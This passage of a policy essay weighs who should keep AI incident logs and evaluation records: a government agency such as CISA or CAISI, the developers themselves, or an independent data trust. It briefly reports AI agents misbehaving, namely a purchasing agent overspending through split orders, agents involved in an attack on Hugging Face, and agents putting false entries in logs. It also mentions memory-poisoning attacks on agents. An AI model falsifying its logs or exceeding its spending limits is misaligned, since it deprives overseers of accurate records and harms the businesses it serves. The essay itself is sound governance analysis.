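The public records exemption for employees' reports helps hide the whistleblower's identity, but the public may not learn of a warning that officials ignored. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger if nobody has broken the law. The state could publish how many warnings it receives and what it does about them, in useful detail without identifying anyone.

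A new privilege could leave employees worse off. The Patient Safety Act penalises people who knowingly or recklessly disclose identifiable work product without permission. An AI law that copied this rule would need an exception for employees who take a document to the authorities.

### Immunity that a company can lose

A legislature could give companies that report incidents immunity from penalties, but withdraw it if they conceal facts, report late or act recklessly. An honest company with an ordinary failure would then have good reason to report it, and a company that had hidden a known danger could not gain immunity by reporting.

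The FAA's waiver and Denmark's immunity come with conditions like these, but both were written mainly for individuals. The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy is designed for companies. A firm that finds its own violation can avoid most penalties if it reports the violation within 21 days and promptly fixes the problem, but not if the violation caused serious harm. The agency can still recover any money the firm saved by breaking the rules.

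In the medical supplier's case, the developer would keep its immunity if it reported the April overspending within the deadline and included the tester's earlier finding. It would lose immunity if it deleted that finding from the report, or if a manager had read the finding and knowingly released the agent with a dangerous fault to meet a launch date.

The recklessness condition gives the developer a reason to leave the tester's finding out of the report, because that finding is also the best evidence that the developer was reckless. A company that honestly reports it may lose its immunity as a result. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring regulators to prove recklessness from the logs, messages and witnesses, without using the report. The developer would still worry that regulators had used the report to decide where to look.

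Deadlines are also hard to set fairly. A deadline that runs from discovery favours companies with poor monitoring, but if it runs from when the company should have discovered the incident, lawyers can argue for months about the date. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within days of working it out, which was prompt under the first rule. But Bonta alleges that it missed or ignored earlier signs, so the announcement may have been weeks late under the second.

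Victims could also object that the bargain denies them compensation. Limiting the immunity to government penalties would answer most of this objection, since the supplier could still recover its $18,000. But developers would value this limited immunity less because they could still be sued.

Companies may not report if their immunity has many conditions, since they cannot be sure of keeping it. A quick ruling on each report would help, but if the safety body decides who was reckless, companies will treat it as an enforcer and write their reports accordingly. The aviation system avoids this by having NASA read the reports and the FAA decide on penalties.

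## Who should keep the records: government, developers or an independent trustee?

Anyone who wants to learn from the medical supplier's overspending, or to sue over it, depends on someone having kept the log. The keeper should be able to protect the records from theft and understand them well enough to answer questions. It should also be free of pressure from the people the records embarrass, last as long as the records matter, and share what it can with other countries. Government agencies, developers and independent trustees each have a serious weakness on at least one of these criteria.

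### The break-in at CISA

CISA is an obvious candidate because it already receives companies' reports of their own weaknesses. It once kept a similar collection of records for the chemical industry. Plants holding dangerous chemicals had to send CISA details of their stocks, weak points and defences through its online Chemical Security Assessment Tool.

In January 2024 an intruder got into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool through an Ivanti remote-access device. Four days earlier, CISA had ordered federal agencies to deal with flaws in those devices. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intruder installed a tool for running commands on the device and used it several times over two days. CISA found no evidence that anyone had taken data.

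However, according to a notice to Congress that Grassley (2025) attached to a letter demanding answers, CISA could not rule out theft "with a high degree of confidence" because the old system recorded too little of what happened inside it. The store held personal details of 506,191 people whom employers had submitted for terrorism checks. CISA had encrypted the details but left copies of the encryption keys in the same environment, though it said the intruder could not have seen the keys.

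CISA stopped collecting the records when the law behind the chemical programme expired in July 2023, but it still held them online six months later. It had no authority to collect the addresses of the people it had vetted, so it had to ask the plants to warn them. A government store of red-team findings would need better logs of its own, a deadline for deleting records it no longer uses, and a way to reach the people whose data it holds.

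### Money, staff and political orders

A government store can also lose its funding. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that security teams around the world can be sure they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the catalogue under a contract with CISA. In April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract was about to expire with no renewal in place. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that CISA extended the $57.8 million contract for 11 months at the last minute.

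The scare lasted about a day, but people who relied on the catalogue began making other plans. The EU launched its own database the following month. Several members of the CVE board set up a foundation to move the catalogue to a nonprofit with international oversight and several funders, according to The Record.

The CVE programme's funding now looks safer. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield) cites sources who think the programme has moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal to formalise the programme, which officials fear could make it too rigid. The catalogue has lasted more than 25 years, longer than most technology companies, and *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that it added over 67,000 entries in less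 than nine months of 2026. Its history is better evidence that relying on one funder is dangerous than that governments are generally unable to keep records.

CISA's workforce also fell from 3,387 before President Trump's inauguration to 2,389 by mid-December 2025, according to figures CyberScoop found in a hearing record. The trade site Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* put it at about 2,200 in June 2026, with a target of 2,800. The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* describes plans to hire 300 people alongside a budget proposal to cut nearly 900 more posts. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) puts the proposed cut at up to 766 posts. It also cites a source who traces the President's hostility to a former CISA director's statement that the 2020 election was secure.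 If that hostility contributed to the loss of about a third of its staff, CISA is a risky place to keep records that might embarrass a government's allies.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit at NIST that tests AI models, has the right expertise but little money or independence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding this year at about $15 million. The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days in the job, and in June the administration stopped the unit from publishing its model assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the National Cyber Director was among the officials who gave the order. Republican Senator Budd (2026) asked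 the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible.

NIST has since posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, so the halt was only partial. This is consistent with a government finding it easier to publish the faults of foreign models than those of domestic ones, though a single assessment is weak evidence.

NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) includes a plan to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. However, IFP, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for its existing tasks, which don't include keeping every developer's logs.

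### What happens when companies keep their own records

A developer knows its own logs best, and leaving them with the developer avoids creating another copy that could be stolen. But the developer also decides how long to keep them. In May 2025, the judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI objected that this harmed users' privacy. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The order shows that a company can keep far more than it normally does, but the court issued it only because of an existing lawsuit.

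Some failures also take a long time to notice. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker can gradually plant harmful instructions in an agent's memory, and that logs kept for only six months may be deleted before anyone recognises the attack.

Selective release can mislead researchers even if the company means no harm. Facebook gave academics a large dataset on how Americans used its site, and in 2021 it admitted that the data left out about half of its US users. It had omitted people whose political leanings it could not detect, so studies of political behaviour had used a badly skewed sample. An Italian researcher found the mistake by comparing the data with figures Facebook had published elsewhere. Outsiders can rarely make such a comparison with an AI developer's logs. METR's investigators noticed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was incomplete, but they were working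 in its offices and could ask for more.

Records are most at risk when a company fails. The blood-testing company Theranos took apart the database holding its patients' test results shortly before it closed in September 2018, while prosecutors were pursuing its founder for fraud. It had given prosecutors a copy, but nobody could open it because the encryption key was missing. The company and the prosecutors blamed each other, and the jury never saw what would probably have been the best evidence of how often the tests failed.

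A sale can preserve records but change who controls them. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the DNA data of about 15 million customers was one of its main assets. A court approved a $305 million sale to a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder. The buyer of a failed AI company might want its logs to train new models but have no interest in its old safety tests. This matters most for small firms, such as one that builds a purchasing agent on another company's model, because they are much more likely to fail than Anthropic or Google.

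### What a data trust is

The third option is to give the records to somebody with no stake in what they reveal. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British nonprofit, defines a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data" in *Defining a data trust*. The ODI's later *What is a data trust* adds that the steward takes on a fiduciary duty, the strictest duty one party can owe another in law. The steward must act loyally for the people they serve and cannot use the position for their own benefit.

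| Part of the trust | What it means | For the purchasing agent's records |
|---|---|---|
| Settlor | Whoever puts the data, or rights over it, into the trust | The developer, and perhaps the medical supplier |
| Trustee | Whoever controls the data and owes the duty of loyalty | An independent board with technical staff |
| Beneficiaries | The people the trustee has to serve | Businesses and members of the public whom AI agents could harm |
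| Purpose | What the trustee may use the data for | Finding and preventing failures of AI systems |
| Access rules | Who may use the data, how, and what they may take away | Approved researchers, working in a secure system |

The best-known academic account of data trusts, *Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019), addresses personal data that companies collect, not AI incident and evaluation records. Because one person has little bargaining power, it proposes that people pool their data rights and have a trustee exercise those rights for them. People could choose among trusts whose terms ranged from cautious to strongly supportive of research.

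In that design, the people who put data into the trust are also its beneficiaries. In a trust for AI records, a developer would deposit data for the benefit of people who might want to expose its mistakes. The trustee's duty of loyalty would be more useful here, because it would forbid the trustee from putting the developer's interests first, but the developer would have much less reason to join.

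English law also makes a trust difficult to set up. It generally doesn't allow a trust that serves a purpose instead of identifiable people unless the purpose is charitable, and data is not property in the ordinary sense. Lawyers who examined the idea for the ODI doubted that a trust in the strict legal sense was the right structure. A nonprofit company set up by a statute that imposes the same duties would probably be safer.

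There is little experience with data trusts. The Open Data Institute (ODI) ran three pilots that ended in March 2019. One explored sharing video and audio of wildlife to help reduce illegal trade, according to the legal news service Out-Law. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, from the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), found that people still needed to work out how to put the idea into practice.

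### The trust that Toronto rejected

The most famous proposal for an independent data trustee failed. In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public agency, chose Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, to plan a new district full of sensors. Residents worried about what the company would do with information collected in streets and parks. In 2018 Sidewalk Labs proposed that an independent "civic data trust" should approve the collection and use of this data.

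The company that wanted to collect the data had therefore designed the body that would supervise it. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, resigned as an adviser in October 2018 because Sidewalk Labs could not promise that other companies would remove personal details when they collected data. The 2019 version, renamed an "urban data trust", was not legally a trust, and the province's privacy commissioner criticised its oversight. In October 2019, Sidewalk Labs agreed to drop the idea and leave data governance to Waterfront Toronto and existing law. It abandoned the project in May 2020, blaming economic uncertainty during the pandemic.

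The trust did not cause the project's collapse, and it never held any data, so the Toronto case doesn't show how well a trust works once it is running. It does suggest that people won't accept a trustee if the main data collector writes its rules.

### Keepers that already work

A project at Yale University comes much closer to what an AI trust would do. In 2011 the device maker Medtronic faced accusations that studies it had paid for understated the harms of a bone-growth product used in spinal surgery. Medtronic gave Yale its full trial data, and Yale commissioned two outside teams to analyse it. In 2013 the teams reported that the product had little or no advantage over an ordinary bone graft.

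In 2014, Johnson & Johnson gave Yale the power to decide who could use its trial data. A researcher submits a plan and signs an agreement, then analyses patients' records on a secure system without being able to download them. Yale has handled hundreds of requests this way. Johnson & Johnson pays for the service, which is an obvious weakness, but it has given up the most important decision, which is who gets access.

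Patient safety organisations, which receive hospitals' privileged error reports, are less open. Federal rules bar health insurers from running one, and require any that is owned by a larger company to keep its records separate from its parent. An inspector general's review in 2019 found that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and that nearly all of them found it valuable.

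Pooling the reports nationally was much slower. The government published the first figures from its combined database in 2019, 14 years after Congress passed the law, partly because hospitals and safety organisations recorded events in different formats. An AI trust would have the same trouble if each developer deposited logs in its own format.

The rules also require a patient safety organisation that closes to pass its records to another such organisation, return them to the hospitals or, if it cannot return them, destroy them. An AI trust should have a named successor, since returning the logs to the developers would defeat the purpose of depositing them.

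### How a trust for AI records could work

Suppose a law requires developers of widely used agents to deposit records, and a researcher wants to know whether purchasing agents split orders more often when their instructions stress that stock must never run out.

1. **Deposit.** Each developer's software sends logs to the trust automatically, within a day, along with evaluation results and the model version. It also sends a digital fingerprint of each log as it is written, so that any later change would show.
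2. **Application.** The researcher states the question, the method, who is paying and any conflict of interest. A panel with no members from the developers decides.
3. **Analysis.** The researcher writes a program using invented logs with the same layout as the real ones. The trust's staff run it on the real logs, which the researcher never sees.
4. **Release.** Staff check that the results contain only totals and rates. The researcher might learn that agents split 9 in 1,000 orders under the instruction about stock and 1 in 1,000 without it.

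Much of the technology exists. ExecutiveGov describes PySyft, from the nonprofit OpenMined, as software that lets people analyse private data without seeing or copying it. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a test in which the evaluator doesn't see the model's inner workings and the model's owner doesn't see the test questions. CAISI has agreed to research such methods with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

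Releasing only totals does not fully protect the people in the logs. Suppose the trust reports that agents split orders at 83 of 1,000 businesses. Somebody then asks the same question but leaves out medical suppliers in one small town, and the answer is 82. If the town has only one medical supplier, its agent must have split an order.

The trust could prevent this by adding a small random number to each answer. If the published figures were 85 and 81, the researcher would still know that the rate was about 8%, but the difference would reveal almost nothing about one supplier. Someone who repeated the question many times could average out the random numbers, so the trust would also have to limit the number of queries.

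Totals also cannot show why a particular failure happened. To explain the Hugging Face attack, METR had to read the agents' reasoning. The trust would need a separate process through which investigators of serious incidents could read complete logs and publish excerpts after a review. Some evaluation results, such as a workable recipe for a pathogen, should be kept out of the trust because a government's classified facilities are better suited to holding them.

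### Funding, capture, subpoenas and users' privacy

If five developers each gave the trust $5 million a year, any one of them could remove a fifth of its budget by leaving. A levy set by law would take away that power, but a hostile legislature could repeal the levy. An endowment is the most secure option and the most expensive to start, since $500 million paying out 4% would provide only $20 million a year.

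Developers could also influence the trust by choosing what to deposit, since a fingerprint can reveal changes to a log but not that a log was never sent. Ansari discusses a proposal for cloud companies, which rent out the computing power that AI runs on, to act as record-keepers. The trust could roughly check deposits against these companies' usage figures. If a developer's agents used a million hours of computing in March and its deposits account for only 800,000, the trust should ask about the rest. The check is weaker where a developer owns its data centres, as Google does.

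Courts can override a trustee's promises. Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep them secret until the speakers died. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed some of the tapes on behalf of the British police, who were investigating a murder. The college fought the subpoenas and got the number of interviews reduced, but it still had to hand some over.

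Congress could protect the trust's copies from subpoenas, as it already does for identifiable data in much federally funded health research. The medical supplier's lawyer would then have to get the log from the developer, which is fair only if the developer still has it. If the developer has deleted it, a court should be able to obtain the trust's copy, because that would be the only remaining evidence.

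Users' privacy is the hardest of these problems. Logs contain medical questions, business secrets and the names of people who never used the system. In the copyright case against OpenAI, the court later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, although the people who wrote them had no part in the dispute. European law gives people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances, and copying every log to a second organisation would make erasure harder.

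The trust could hold much less, perhaps only the logs flagged by an automated check and a random sample of one in 1,000. For 100 million tasks, that sample would be 100,000 logs. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 tasks would appear in about 100 of them, which is plenty to study. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would probably appear once or not at all, so the trust would depend on the automated check to catch it. I think that limitation is reasonable if it avoids storing everybody's conversations.

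| Test | Government agency | Developer | Independent trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Has classified facilities, but CISA could not tell whether an intruder had taken data | Avoids extra copies, but OpenAI's agents put false entries in its logs | Would hold many companies' logs in one place, which makes it a tempting target |
| Skill | Strong at the UK institute; CAISI has good staff but few of them | Strongest on its own systems | Would have to compete with developers for staff |
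| Independence | Free of the developers, but open to political orders | Weakest | Good if developers neither choose the trustees nor control the budget |
| Staying power | CVE has lasted over 25 years, with one serious scare | Ends with the company or its deletion schedule | Unproven; Yale's project has lasted since 2011 |
| Sharing across borders | Follows its government's foreign policy | Can share worldwide by contract, if it wants to | Could admit foreign researchers, but local courts can still reach it |

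An independent trust looks like the best keeper for ordinary logs and evaluation results, mainly because developers and governments both have reasons to hide some of them. This argument is based more on the weaknesses of the other two options than on anything data trusts have achieved. Developers should also have to keep the original records for a fixed period, in case the trust fails.

### Is "national" the right scope?

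The same purchasing agent might work for suppliers in Ohio, Germany and Japan. If it splits orders in all three places, three governments could each receive one report and treat it as an isolated incident. Pustozerova and colleagues note that an agent may also act in several jurisdictions during one task, and that nobody has settled how the law should deal with this.

Common reporting forms would help officials in, say, Germany and Japan recognise that they are dealing with the same failure. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 criteria, most of them optional, covering details such as the type of harm, its severity and the system involved. But the framework does not give either country's officials the log of the incident, which may be on a server in the United States.

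Governments have also worked together on evaluations. Ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, launched a network of government AI institutes in November 2024 and have since run joint tests. The American and British institutes have an agreement to share research and model testing, though Transformer suggests the British one has made better use of it. But NIST says CAISI's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so a European regulator asking CAISI for evidence against an American developer might not get it quickly.

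A single world archive of AI logs would also immediately face conflicting national laws. A 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data controlled by a company under US jurisdiction, even if the data is stored abroad. European privacy law restricts handing personal data to foreign courts without an international agreement. China forbids organisations from giving foreign courts or police any data stored in China without official permission.

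Researchers could avoid much of this by sending their queries to wherever the logs are held. The FDA's Sentinel system already works this way within the United States. It sends the same program to health insurers and other organisations, which each run it on their own patients' records and return only summary results. Trusts in the United States, Europe and Japan could each run the query about split orders on their own logs, then add up the results.

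Each country would still need its own law, because only a state can force a developer to preserve a log or deposit it. But a country that treated the results as national property would learn about failures abroad only after its own businesses had suffered them. Sharing the order-splitting rate with Japan would do the United States almost no harm, but a working method for breaking into power grids could do great harm if shared, and governments will probably exchange such findings only with close allies.
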